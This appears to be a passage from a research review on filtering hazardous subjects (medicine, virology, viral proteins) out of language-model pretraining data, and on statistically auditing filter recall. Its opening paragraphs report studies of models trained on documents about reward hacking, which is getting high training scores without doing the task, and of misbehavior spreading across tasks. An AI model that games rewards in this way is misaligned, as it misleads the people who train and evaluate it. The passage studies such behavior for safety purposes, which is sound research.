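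Fine-tuning experiments suggest that a small amount of data can be enough to change a model's behavior. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents about reward hacking, which is getting a high score in training without doing the intended task. The documents were meant to stop reward hacking from leading to broader misalignment, but the model's misalignment score ended up higher than without them. Reducing the synthetic documents from about 56,000 to 1,500, and from 50 to 1 percent of the training mix, did not weaken this effect, and the score rose slightly. Because the number and share of documents fell together, the experiment does not separate their effects.

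The effect of pretraining text may also depend on the difficulty of the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial world and varied the share of pretraining data that showed the misaligned way of doing each task. The researchers then trained the models to do the tasks the aligned way, and finally trained them for eight updates to misbehave on one task. The pretraining share hardly affected how far the misbehavior spread to other tasks when that one task was easy, but when it was hard, a larger share raised the spread from about 0.20 to 0.37 of the effect on the task itself. The number of pretraining updates was fixed, so a larger share again meant a larger number of misaligned examples.

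None of this work varies model size and the amount of misaligned text separately. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed amount of text is enough at larger scales. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that earlier studies had not tested alignment midtraining on frontier models, and trains a model similar to o4-mini on documents about aligned AI. A study of misaligned text would need an unmodified control at every size, because a model's dispositions can change even without added text. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) trained 255 models on standard corpora and found that some risky behaviors, including those related to gaining influence, increased during pretraining, while others did not.

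## What happens to filtered models as they grow

A more direct test of whether larger models need filters with higher recall is to train models of several sizes on text with a subject filtered out, and compare each with an unfiltered model of the same size. If larger models learn more from the documents a filter misses, a filter with constant recall should make less difference as models grow. In three such series of experiments, the filter made more difference as models grew.

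In these experiments, the *forget domain* is the subject the filter should keep out of the model, and the *retain domain* is everything the model should still learn.

### Medical text

Rathi and Radford used medicine as the forget domain because the models they could afford to train were too small to show dangerous capabilities. They trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In early trials with ordinary web pages, even their largest models did poorly on medical tests without any filter, so there would have been no medical ability for a filter to prevent.

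The models came in six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the training text grew from about 1.2 billion to 36 billion tokens. One filter removed whole documents, and two others worked on individual tokens. *Loss masking* left medical tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. *Token removal* also replaced these tokens with a placeholder, so the model could not read them.

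To compare filters across sizes, Rathi and Radford measured each model's loss on medical research articles and converted it into a *compute slowdown*. They plotted the unfiltered models' loss against the compute that went into training them. For each filtered model, they then read off the compute C_b at which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss. If training the filtered model took compute C_f, the slowdown is

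S = C_f / C_b

Slowdowns grew with model size for every filter. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal.

These slowdowns can also be expressed as model sizes. In compute-optimal training, compute rises with the square of model size, so a slowdown of S is like dividing the number of parameters by √S. The largest model trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the largest trained with token removal about as well as one with 22 million. The main series had no model that small, so the slowdown figure of 7,000 depends on the shape of the loss curve at very small sizes.

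Loss probably also exaggerates the advantage of filtering tokens. A model never trained to predict medical words will give them a low probability even where it can follow the text. For this reason, Rathi and Radford also gave their largest models medical exam questions. All the filtered models scored near chance on two multiple-choice tests, although the token-filtered models scored somewhat lower than the document-filtered one on one of them. The difference was clearer in written answers to health questions, where token filtering made answers about ten times less correct and document filtering reduced correctness by less. The smaller models were too weak for these tests even without filtering, so the evidence that filtering works better at larger scales comes from loss alone.

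### Wrong labels

In the same work, Rathi and Radford tested imperfect filters by randomly flipping some of the labels from their best token classifier, from medical to harmless or the reverse. They then trained a series of models, with up to 521 million parameters, at each level of noise.

The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. If a share r of its labels is flipped, the error rate becomes

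error = 0.11 + 0.78r

Flipping 5 percent of the labels therefore raises the error rate to 14.9 percent, and flipping 10 percent raises it to 18.8 percent.

The slowdown fell as a power law as the labeling error rate rose, so each halving of the error rate multiplies the slowdown by the same factor. Small increases above 11 percent made the filter much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the labels were already poor.

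This suggests that the last few points of accuracy matter most, but the experiment doesn't test error rates as low as a hazard filter would need. Its lowest error rate is 11 percent, while some targets in the worked example require a filter to miss less than 1 percent of hazardous documents. The reference labels also came from an automatic method that makes mistakes, so the true error rate at the starting point is uncertain.

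The error rate also differs from the miss rate, because flips go both ways. If the filter originally caught 90 percent of medical tokens, flipping 5 percent of the labels would lower its recall to 86 percent and make it remove about 5 percent of the harmless text. Losing harmless text should make a model slightly worse at everything, including medicine, so the experiment may understate the harm done by the misses. Random flips also usually let through single tokens, whereas real misses are more likely to let through whole passages.

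Rathi and Radford also tried switching on loss masking partway through training. Starting 40 percent of the way through made the filter about ten times less effective. Early exposure seems to matter more here than it did for planted passages. One of Wei and colleagues' models was trained on such passages only in the first quarter of training and no longer had them memorized at the end. Knowledge of a broad subject may last better because later text keeps drawing on it.

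### Rarer subjects

Medicine makes up a large part of educational web text. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on much less common subjects in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The paper is mainly about a way to confine a subject to a removable part of a model, but they also trained filtered models for comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

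The models trained mostly on educational web pages and computer code. Their training text also included papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a little-used programming language. Each of these four subjects made up 0.25 percent of the tokens, or about 2.4 million tokens for the smallest model and 250 million for the largest. In the comparison across model sizes, the filter kept virology and removed the other three.

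Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, which is the fraction of an unfiltered model's training after which it matches the filtered model's final loss. A ratio of 0.5 means the filtered model finished with the loss the unfiltered model had reached halfway through training. The ratio fell on the removed subjects as models grew, so larger filtered models were further behind their unfiltered counterparts. It stayed close to 1 on virology and general text. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters, so the trend is less certain at those sizes.

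The compute ratio can't be compared directly with the slowdown that Rathi and Radford calculated, because the ratio measures progress within one training run at a fixed model size, while the slowdown comes from comparing models of different sizes.

This filter selected documents by source, so it removed every paper in the chosen collections but left in any discussion of cybersecurity or nuclear physics on ordinary web pages, which made up 83 percent of the training text. The number of such pages grew about a hundredfold from the smallest corpus to the largest, and the filter still became more effective. However, most of those pages were probably far less technical than the papers.

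Roland and colleagues also tested a known and much higher miss rate. They hid half of the labels from the filter while training a 400-million-parameter model, so the filter removed only half of the documents on each subject. The compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85, meaning that a filter with 50 percent recall set the model back by only 15 percent of a training run.

Halfway through its training, the unfiltered model had seen as much text on each subject as the half-filtered model saw in total. If only this text mattered, the ratio would have been about 0.5. Either general text produced much of the remaining improvement, or the second half of the text on each subject taught the unfiltered model little.

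Roland and colleagues suggest that the gap widens with size because a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can learn from the text the filter keeps. A larger model has already learned most of this, so more of its improvement on a subject has to come from text about that subject. They present this as speculation, but it fits the ranking rule from Huang and colleagues' simple network, which learns common features first and rare ones only once it has spare capacity.

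### Viral proteins

The third series used models trained on proteins instead of text. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in a sequence. Such models can help researchers design proteins, and might also help someone design dangerous viruses. For this reason, the developers of at least two open biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left viral data out of training.

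Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 49 million protein sequences. They used four filters, each of which removed everything the narrower ones did:

- proteins from virus families that infect humans (0.11 percent of sequences)
- proteins from virus families that infect any animal, plant or other complex organism (0.26 percent)
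- all viral proteins (0.88 percent)
- all viral proteins and any other proteins with similar sequences (4.8 percent)

Every model trained for the same number of steps on about 315 billion tokens, so the amount of relevant material left in the corpus did not grow with model size, unlike in the two language-model series. This separates the effect of a larger model from that of a larger corpus.

All four filters generally had a larger effect on larger models, although Maiwald and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models with only the two strictest. The table shows how much those two filters raised the loss on viral proteins. The last column shows how much of the strictest filter's effect disappears if the similar non-viral proteins stay in the corpus.

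| Parameters | All viral proteins removed | Similar proteins removed too | Part lost by keeping similar proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.007 | not detectable |
| 35 million | +0.019 | +0.020 | not detectable |
| 150 million | +0.074 | +0.086 | 14% |
| 650 million | +0.125 | +0.161 | 22% |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | +0.259 | 33% |

The loss on non-viral proteins hardly changed at any size.

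The last column matters for recall. Both filters became more effective as models grew, but the narrower one fell further behind the stricter one. The smallest models learned nothing measurable about viruses from similar non-viral proteins, while the largest used them to make up a third of the difference. Larger models therefore learned more from the same amount of related material that a filter left in. That material contained more than four times as many sequences as the viral proteins themselves, so a few missed viral proteins might have a much smaller effect.

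At 650 million parameters, the strictest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much, so removing a small, well-chosen set produced most of the benefit.

The models also had to predict how mutations affect proteins. The researchers scored how well each model's ranking of the mutations matched the ranking measured in the laboratory, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the model trained without viral proteins, so the gap between them widened.

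Filtering raised the loss much more on some viruses than on others, which the averages don't show. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78 percent of the increase in loss at 3 billion parameters. For influenza A, removing all viral proteins raised the loss of the 650-million-parameter model by only 0.008. Filtering tended to raise the loss more on families that the unfiltered model predicted well, and that model predicted retroviruses best. The small effect on influenza A therefore doesn't show how well the filter would work on a model that could learn more about that virus.

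Each result also comes from a single training run, and the models trained for less than a third as many steps as their published counterparts. Longer training would probably have widened the gap, since over the last 50,000 steps at 650 million parameters, loss on viral proteins fell by 0.037 for the unfiltered model and by 0.010 for the most strictly filtered one.

### Relative and absolute effects

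Filtered models can learn more about the forget domain as they grow, even while the gap between them and unfiltered models widens. Suppose that an unfiltered model's loss on the forget domain is 4.0 × C^(−0.06) and a filtered model's is 4.2 × C^(−0.04), where C is training compute relative to the smallest model. Compute grows a hundredfold each time the model becomes ten times larger.

| Model size | Compute | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Gap | Slowdown |
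|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.03 | 3.49 | 0.46 | 10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.30 | 2.91 | 0.60 | 49 |

Filtered models still get better at predicting the forget domain as they grow, although the gap and the slowdown suggest that the filter works better at larger sizes. The filtered model's loss falls from 4.20 to 2.91, and the largest filtered model predicts the domain better than the unfiltered model a tenth of its size.

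If a model becomes dangerous once its loss drops below 3.0, unfiltered models reach that point at a compute of about 120 and filtered models at about 4,500. The filter doesn't prevent the danger but delays it until models are about six times larger.

A filtered model trained with compute C matches an unfiltered one trained with compute C/S, where S is the slowdown. The filtered model therefore keeps improving in absolute terms as long as the slowdown grows more slowly than compute. In the table, compute grows 10,000-fold and the slowdown only about 21-fold.

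The same reasoning applies to the medical experiments. Between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, compute grew almost 900-fold, while the slowdown from document filtering reached only 30-fold. The largest model with document filtering matched an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters. The smallest cannot have matched an unfiltered model with many more than 61 million parameters, unless filtering somehow helped it learn medicine. So the filtered models became much better at predicting medical text as they grew. The slowdown alone doesn't show whether models trained with token removal also improved, but Rathi and Radford report that their loss on medical text still fell with compute, only more slowly than without a filter.

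A developer should set the recall target by the filtered model's absolute performance, because that determines how much the model can help someone build a weapon. The slowdown relative to an unreleased, unfiltered model is still useful for deciding whether a filter is worthwhile.

However, a larger model would get better at predicting medical text even with a perfect filter, because it learns more grammar, statistics and general biology from the rest of the data. Absolute improvement therefore does not show that the missed documents caused it. Isolating their effect would require comparing an imperfect filter with a nearly perfect one at each model size.

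### What the tests imply for missed documents

Since Rathi and Radford used the same classifiers at every size in their main series, the miss rate stayed roughly constant while the number of missed tokens grew about 30-fold. The larger filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered models, although according to the simple argument they should have learned more from each missed token and closed some of the gap.

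A rough calculation suggests that the largest filtered model learned little from the medical tokens the filter missed. The document classifier labeled 18 percent of documents as medical, and about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. If these documents were of average length, at least 9 percent of all tokens were medical. If the token filter missed a tenth of those, the largest model trained on about 330 million medical tokens. It predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, which would have trained on about 40 million medical tokens.

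Some of this is because token filtering inflates the loss, and the tokens a filter misses are probably the least informative. But a real filter would miss those tokens too. So the evidence up to 1.8 billion parameters counts against the idea that a filter with constant recall soon stops working.

The evidence is weaker for rare subjects. In the earlier worked example, one document in 100,000 was hazardous. Each subject that Roland and colleagues removed was about 250 times as common as that, and medicine was thousands of times as common. After a filter with 90 percent recall, medicine would still make up nearly 1 percent of the training tokens.

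The gap between filtered and unfiltered models can keep growing for longer when the subject is common. A model with 1.8 billion parameters is far from learning all of medicine, so an unfiltered model's lead continues to grow with model size. But with a narrow hazard described in a few hundred documents, an unfiltered model can't improve much more once it has learned nearly everything in them. A larger filtered model can still catch up by learning from the few documents that the filter missed.

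Comparisons between filters also give some support to the argument for higher recall. The narrower virus filter left in similar proteins, which mattered more in larger models. In the medical experiments, token filtering scaled better than document filtering, which leaves medical passages in documents that are mostly about something else. Only 23 percent of documents contained no medical tokens, so there were many such passages. This medical evidence is only suggestive, because token filtering differs from document filtering in other ways and its losses are hard to compare. But as models grow, a filter can become more effective relative to no filter and still become less effective relative to a stricter one.

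### How the trend could reverse

Rathi and Radford warn of U-shaped scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective as models grow, then less effective once they can learn from the few samples the filter misses. They add that a very capable model might learn from a few examples in its prompt, perhaps supplied by a search tool, which even perfect recall in the pretraining filter would not prevent. They expect filtering to remain useful in either case, because a model that has to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject gives other safeguards more text in which to detect misuse.

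The simple network that Huang and colleagues analyzed shows how a reversal could happen. The table shows what fraction of the rare task from the earlier example a network learns.

| Width of the network | No filter | 90% recall | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 20 | 61% | 0% | 61 |
| 40 | 76% | 0% | 76 |
| 50 | 83% | 61% | 22 |
| 100 | 92% | 76% | 16 |

The filter's benefit grows across widths of 10, 20 and 40, but most of it is gone at 50. Testing only the three smaller widths would therefore wrongly suggest that the filter becomes more effective with size. The change is abrupt because the task's first feature accounts for most of what there is to learn. For a real subject, the benefit would probably shrink more gradually.

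The three series don't show whether such a turn occurs at sizes larger than those they cover. Their largest language model has 5 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues trained a slightly larger model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered data, and the filter worked well, but they trained only one size, so their result can't show a trend with size.

Casper and colleagues note that an implementation of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, a family of open models from OpenAI whose larger version has about 120 billion parameters. Model size could explain this, but so could low recall or a poor choice of what to remove, just as well. They point out that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered, which makes such comparisons difficult. They also conclude from existing work that filtering out a whole field of science gives more durable protection than filtering out a niche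 topic. If they are right, results for medicine may overstate how well filtering would work for a narrow hazard.

To find a turn, researchers would need to vary recall and model size separately. At each size they could train one model on unfiltered text, one on text with every known document on the subject removed, and one with an ordinary filter. The effect of the missed documents is then

q = (L_perfect − L_filter) / (L_perfect − L_unfiltered)

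where each L is the loss on the forget domain. If q is 0, the missed documents taught the model nothing. If it is 1, the filter might as well not have been there. A filter whose q rises with size at constant recall is losing ground, and a developer would need higher recall to keep q where it was.

This measure can show a problem long before the slowdown starts to fall. In the protein experiments, q is the last column of the table if we assume the strictest filter is perfect. It rose from 14 to 33 percent as models grew from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, while the gap to the unfiltered model more than doubled.

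Roland and colleagues hid half the labels in an experiment that has most of the right design, but they ran it at only one size. Repeating it at all seven sizes with 50, 90 and 99 percent of the labeled documents removed would show how q depends on both recall and size. The researchers should choose the missed documents by running a real filter instead of at random, since a filter tends to miss certain kinds of document. They would also need a subject much rarer than 0.25 percent of the text, and test questions about facts that appear only in the missed documents, because average loss can fail to show that a model has learned a few important facts.

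Such a series would have to extend well beyond current sizes to be reassuring about the largest models. Rathi and Radford call for experiments above 7 billion parameters. An increase in q below that size would be a clear warning, but a flat q would only show that any increase starts at a larger size.

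## Measuring recall when hazardous documents are rare

A recall target is useful only if a developer can check whether a filter meets it. Published recall figures come from test sets in which hazardous documents are common and labeled. In a pretraining corpus, perhaps one document in 100,000 is hazardous, and nobody knows which.

### The test sets behind published figures

The blocklist recall of 98.2 percent that O'Brien and colleagues reported comes from a test set of 30,330 documents, of which 10,809 were on the unwanted subject. These were of three kinds:

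- 2,444 scientific papers that experts had chosen
- 7,338 versions of such papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles
- 1,027 web documents that a language model had labeled as being on the subject

The test papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the blocklist's terms, so the test mostly measures how well terms from some papers in the collection match the others.

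The researchers drew the web documents only from those the blocklist had already flagged, so it was bound to catch all of them. These documents therefore don't show how the blocklist performs on ordinary text. The published figures fit this, since recall of 98.02 percent without the web documents and 98.21 percent with them both work out to about 194 misses.

The test can't measure how many web documents on the subject the blocklist missed. The flagged documents on the subject made up about 0.96 percent of the corpus. Recall on the corpus would reach 98.2 percent only if no more than about one in 5,200 unflagged documents were on the subject. If it were one in 1,000, recall would be 91 percent, and if it were one in 100, recall would be 51 percent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their labeled data consist almost entirely of scientific papers and that classifiers trained on them may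 do worse on other text.

Rathi and Radford report F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). On a test set of educational web pages, their best token classifier scored 0.894 and their document classifier 0.941. The first score is compatible with any recall from 81 to 100 percent, depending on precision, and the second with any from 89 to 100 percent. They also set the thresholds to maximize F1, which counts misses and false alarms equally, although a miss is usually much worse for a hazard filter.

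Rathi and Radford also labeled their test set automatically. They used a language model to label documents and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to label tokens. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of 600 medical features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated one. The F1 scores therefore measure agreement with imperfect labels. Rathi and Radford say the token labels are noisy in systematic ways and that a good classifier would not match them perfectly.

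Even with perfect labels, recall on a test set can differ from recall on the corpus because the two contain different mixes of hazardous documents. Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of hazardous papers but only 60 percent of hazardous forum posts. If the hazardous documents in the test set are 80 percent papers and 20 percent forum posts, the filter's recall is 91 percent. In a corpus with the opposite mix, it is 68 percent.

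### Sampling the documents that passed

A developer can't tell how many hazardous documents a filter missed without labeling some of the documents that passed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this by comparing two corpora that differ only in the documents that pass. In one, some of these documents are harmless, and in the other they are all hazardous. The removed documents are the same in both corpora, so labeling only those would give the same result.

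Lawyers have the same problem in electronic discovery, where one side in a lawsuit must hand over the relevant documents from a collection too large to read. Software picks out documents that are likely to be relevant, and reviewers can then label a random sample of the rest. This elusion test estimates *elusion*, the share of the remaining documents that are relevant.

For a pretraining filter, elusion is the share p of passed documents that are hazardous. A random sample of n passed documents contains no hazardous ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5 percent whenever p is greater than about 3/n. If the sample contains no hazardous documents, the developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that p is at most about 3/n. To show that at most 250 of a billion passed documents are hazardous, the developer needs 3/n to equal 250 in a billion, which means sampling 12 million documents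 and finding no hazardous ones.

The table gives the sample size needed for each of the three corpora in the earlier worked example, again with 1,000 tokens per document. The calculations assume that the filter removes only a small part of the corpus.

| Corpus (tokens) | Documents | Labels needed to show at most 250 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 260 billion | 260 million | 3.1 million |
| 1.4 trillion | 1.4 billion | 17 million |
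| 15 trillion | 15 billion | 180 million |

These numbers apply only if the sample contains no hits, which will rarely happen with a filter that barely meets the target. If the filter missed exactly 250 of a billion documents, a sample of 12 million would contain three of them on average and would contain none only 5 percent of the time. To pass the test about three times in four, the filter could miss only about 25.

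Choosing which documents to label in a more elaborate way can't reduce the number of labels needed by much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that any test with this kind of guarantee needs a number of labels roughly proportional to the number of passed documents divided by the number of misses to rule out. For a billion passed documents and a limit of 250 misses, a test that wrongly approves a bad filter at most 5 percent of the time and approves a perfect one at least 95 percent of the time would need at least 3.6 million labels on average.

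The guarantee also requires the developer to finalize the filter before looking at the labels. If the developer finds a missed document in the sample and adds a rule to catch it, they need a fresh sample to approve the revised filter, which could mean another 12 million labels.

An elusion test puts an upper bound on the number of misses, the number a developer needs to compare with k. To express the result as recall, the developer also has to estimate how many hazardous documents the filter caught. In one example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers label 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant, then label 300 of the others and find none. The estimated recall is 100 percent, but the lower bound at 95 percent confidence is only 85.3 percent.

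Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that in legal discovery, a small sample may contain none of the relevant documents a system missed, which can be misread as evidence of perfect recall. People who test their own systems therefore have a reason to keep samples small. Small samples also bias the estimate upward. In one of Webber's examples, true recall was 25 percent, but estimates based on 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents averaged 31 percent.

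According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), practitioners developed "an odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points. If a sample of that size from a billion documents that passed the filter contained no hazardous ones, the filter could still have missed 1.25 million. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors of exaggerating how accurately samples can measure recall, partly by quoting a margin of error that does not apply to recall.

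Recall estimates are imprecise even when relevant documents are fairly common. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyzed a case in which an expert labeled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. One system's estimated recall was 87.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 77.9 to 94.2 percent. If only one document in 100,000 were hazardous, finding 73 would take a random sample of about 7.3 million documents.

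### Sampling by score

A random sample spends nearly all its labels on documents that are obviously harmless. Stratified sampling instead divides the passed documents into groups, or strata, according to a classifier's score, and samples more heavily where hazardous documents are more likely. If stratum s has N_s documents, and reviewers label n_s of them and find r_s hazardous, the estimated number of misses is

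M = Σ N_s × r_s / n_s

The estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is poor, because the labels come from reviewers and the classifier only decides where they look.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a simple filter from ten keywords and tested it on 1.7 million news comments, about 100,000 of which were toxic. The filter was correct on nearly 95 percent of comments but caught only a third of the toxic ones, so its high overall accuracy was a poor guide to its recall. Toxic comments made up 4.1 percent of those that passed. To estimate that share with fewer labels, the researchers grouped the comments that passed by a separate classifier's scores, labeled a few in each group, and used the results to decide where to label more. The best version of this method needed about half as many labels as random sampling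 to estimate the share to within a fifth of its true value.

Hazardous documents may be thousands of times rarer, which would make the savings harder to obtain. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) notes that few methods work for very rare categories when labels are scarce. The table shows a hypothetical test on a billion documents that passed the filter, using 210,000 labels. The upper bounds all hold at once with 95 percent confidence.

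| Score | Documents | Labeled | Hazardous found | Estimated misses | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 10,000 | 15 | 150 | 260 |
| Middle | 10 million | 100,000 | 1 | 100 | 610 |
| Lowest | 989.9 million | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 40,500 |
| Total | 1 billion | 210,000 | 16 | 250 | about 41,400 |

The best estimate is 250 misses, but there could be more than 40,000. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the lowest stratum, which is so large that even a tiny share of hazardous documents would mean many misses.

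A simple random sample of 210,000 would probably have contained no hazardous documents, which would give an estimate of zero misses and an upper bound of about 14,300. Stratification gives a much better estimate here but a weaker guarantee. It also found 16 missed documents, from which the developer can learn what kinds of text get through.

To get a lower bound without millions more labels, the developer would have to assume that hazardous documents are rarer in the lowest stratum than in the middle one. If their rate there were at most a hundredth of the middle stratum's estimated one in 100,000, the lowest stratum would contain at most about 100 hazardous documents. The assumption is plausible if the classifier recognizes every kind of hazardous document, but any kind it doesn't recognize would get the lowest scores. Grouping documents with a different classifier from the one in the filter,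 as Wei, Zufall and Jia did, helps because documents the filter misses may still fall in a higher stratum.

### Planting test documents

Another approach is to add known hazardous documents to the corpus, run the filter, and count how many it removes. This takes much less work because nobody has to search for rare documents. If a filter catches all of 299 planted documents, its recall on documents of that kind is at least 99 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Showing 99.83 percent recall, the target for 15 trillion tokens in the worked example, requires the filter to catch all of about 1,800 planted documents. An elusion test would require 180 million labels.

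The result applies to the whole corpus only if the planted documents resemble the hazardous documents already in it. Ideally, they would be a random sample of those documents, but drawing one would require finding the hazardous documents first. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn against using documents that a filter selected and reviewers then judged relevant, because the filter is already known to catch them. The web documents in the blocklist test set had this problem.

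Testers can also use planted documents to find out which changes to a text let it past the filter. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a stress test that starts with known relevant documents and generates variants, such as paraphrases and copies with spelling changes or the errors software makes when reading scanned pages. The tester then measures the share of variants that escape and the share of documents with at least one version that escapes. If no variant of any of 300 documents escapes, the second share is at most 1.2 percent, with 97.5 percent confidence. This bound applies only to the kinds of variant the tester generated.

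Several versions of one document provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated documents, because a filter tends to catch or miss them together. The 9,782 papers and rewrites in O'Brien and colleagues' test set come from only about a quarter as many distinct papers. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari avoid this problem by picking one variant of each document at random when they estimate the average escape rate.

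For a realistic test, the developer should plant the documents before any other processing, because extracting text from web pages or splitting long documents may damage the passage that the filter needs. The developer also has to mark the planted documents in a way that the filter can't detect and, before training, remove any that pass the filter.

### Comparing two filters

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is capture and recapture, and a developer can use it with two filters in place of two catches. If filter A finds a hazardous documents, filter B finds b, and both find m of the same ones, the estimated total is

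H = a × b / m

The formula assumes that the two filters make independent errors, meaning that B finds the same share of hazardous documents whether A found or missed them. Suppose there are 10,000 hazardous documents, A finds 9,000 and B finds 8,000. If their errors are independent, 7,200 documents appear in both sets, and the formula gives the correct total of 10,000. Together the filters find 9,800, a combined recall of 98 percent.

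Now suppose 500 of the 10,000 documents are in a language neither filter can read. The filters still find 9,000 and 8,000 documents, and their errors on the remaining 9,500 are independent.

| | Estimated | True |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Recall of filter A | 94.7% | 90.0% |
| Combined recall | 99.2% | 94.2% |
| Documents that both miss | 79 | 579 |

The 500 unreadable documents don't appear in the data, so the method leaves them out of the total and overestimates recall. The true number of misses is more than seven times the estimate.

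Errors of this kind are likely because developers often build filters from similar material. O'Brien and colleagues used the same language model to extract terms for their blocklist and to label some of their classifier's training data, and they used the same collection of papers for both. A document with unfamiliar vocabulary might get past both filters.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate the share of relevant documents that two detectors both miss by multiplying the first detector's miss rate by the second's miss rate on the relevant documents the first one missed. Capture-recapture replaces the second factor with the second detector's miss rate on relevant documents the first one found, which is easier to measure but may be much lower. Labeling only the documents that at least one detector found can't show whether this substitution is justified, just as labeling only the documents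 a single filter removed can't reveal what it missed.

The comparison can still show that A's recall is too low, if B finds many hazardous documents that A missed. If B finds few, A's recall may be adequate, or A and B may be missing the same documents.

### When labeling errors outnumber the misses

These calculations have assumed that the labels are correct. Suppose a labeler wrongly marks one harmless document in 10,000 as hazardous, which is very accurate by most standards. In a sample of 12 million, that produces about 1,200 false alarms. If the filter had missed 250 hazardous documents in a billion, the sample would contain only about three of them. Treating 1,200 false alarms as real would lead to an estimate of 100,000 missed documents per billion, even if the filter had missed none.

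False alarms are a serious problem, but they at least make the filter look worse than it is. A developer can have experts recheck all 1,200 flagged documents. People could hardly label the full sample, since 12 million documents at one minute each would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work. In practice, a language model would have to do the first round of labeling.

Hazardous documents that the labeler fails to recognize are a more serious problem, because they make the filter look better than it is and nobody checks them again. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that if the labeler recognizes at least a share s of hazardous documents, dividing the upper bound by s corrects for the ones it misses. If the labeler recognizes two thirds of them, the sample needed rises from 12 million to 18 million. But the labeler has to recognize at least that share of the hazardous documents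 the filter missed, which are probably harder to recognize than average. If the same language model helped to build the filter, it may overlook the same documents, so the first round should use a different model.

Experts also disagree about which documents count as relevant. In the legal case that Cormack and Grossman reanalyzed, junior lawyers rejected 34 percent of the documents that an expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61 percent of those that the lawyers accepted. One software system selected 97 percent of the documents the expert considered relevant, but recall fell to 64 percent after the lawyers discarded the selected documents they thought irrelevant.

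Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by dividing the number of documents that both reviewers mark as relevant by the number that at least one of them marks. In earlier studies, this figure ranged from 0.16 to 0.35 for different professional reviewers, and from 0.60 to 0.81 for one expert who labeled the same documents twice. Legal relevance may be harder to judge than whether a text contains a dangerous protocol, but many hazardous documents are also borderline. A measured recall of 99.8 percent means little if a second expert would label a tenth of the hazardous documents differently. Developers therefore need a written definition of hazardous content with examples of borderline cases, and should report how often their reviewers agree.

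### Misses that cluster in one subtopic

A filter with high overall recall can still miss every document on one subtopic, which the pretrained model can then learn as if there were no filter. If 10,000 hazardous documents are divided equally among 100 subtopics, a filter that misses all 100 documents on one subtopic but catches the rest has 99 percent recall.

The neglected category could also be a language or a format. English blocklist terms will miss much of a protocol written in German, and a classifier trained on papers may miss the same instructions in a forum post, a table or a video transcript. O'Brien and colleagues added lectures, exams and articles to their test set for this reason, but their recall figure combines these with the papers, so it doesn't show whether the blocklist worked equally well on each format.

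A random sample of passed documents gives a valid bound on the total number of misses even if they are all in one subtopic, but it may not reveal the gap. A sample just large enough to rule out 250 misses would contain about one of the 100 documents on average, and would contain none of them about 30 percent of the time. Finding one of them also wouldn't show that the filter misses the whole subtopic. Planted documents are better for finding such gaps, if the developer thinks of the right categories.

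A developer should therefore report recall separately for each subtopic, language and format. The test of biological knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues used divides its questions into six topics, including reverse genetics, viral vectors and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. To show with 95 percent overall confidence that recall is at least 99 percent on all six, a developer would need to plant 477 documents per topic, and the filter would have to catch every one. That is 2,862 documents in total, compared with 299 for a single pooled figure.

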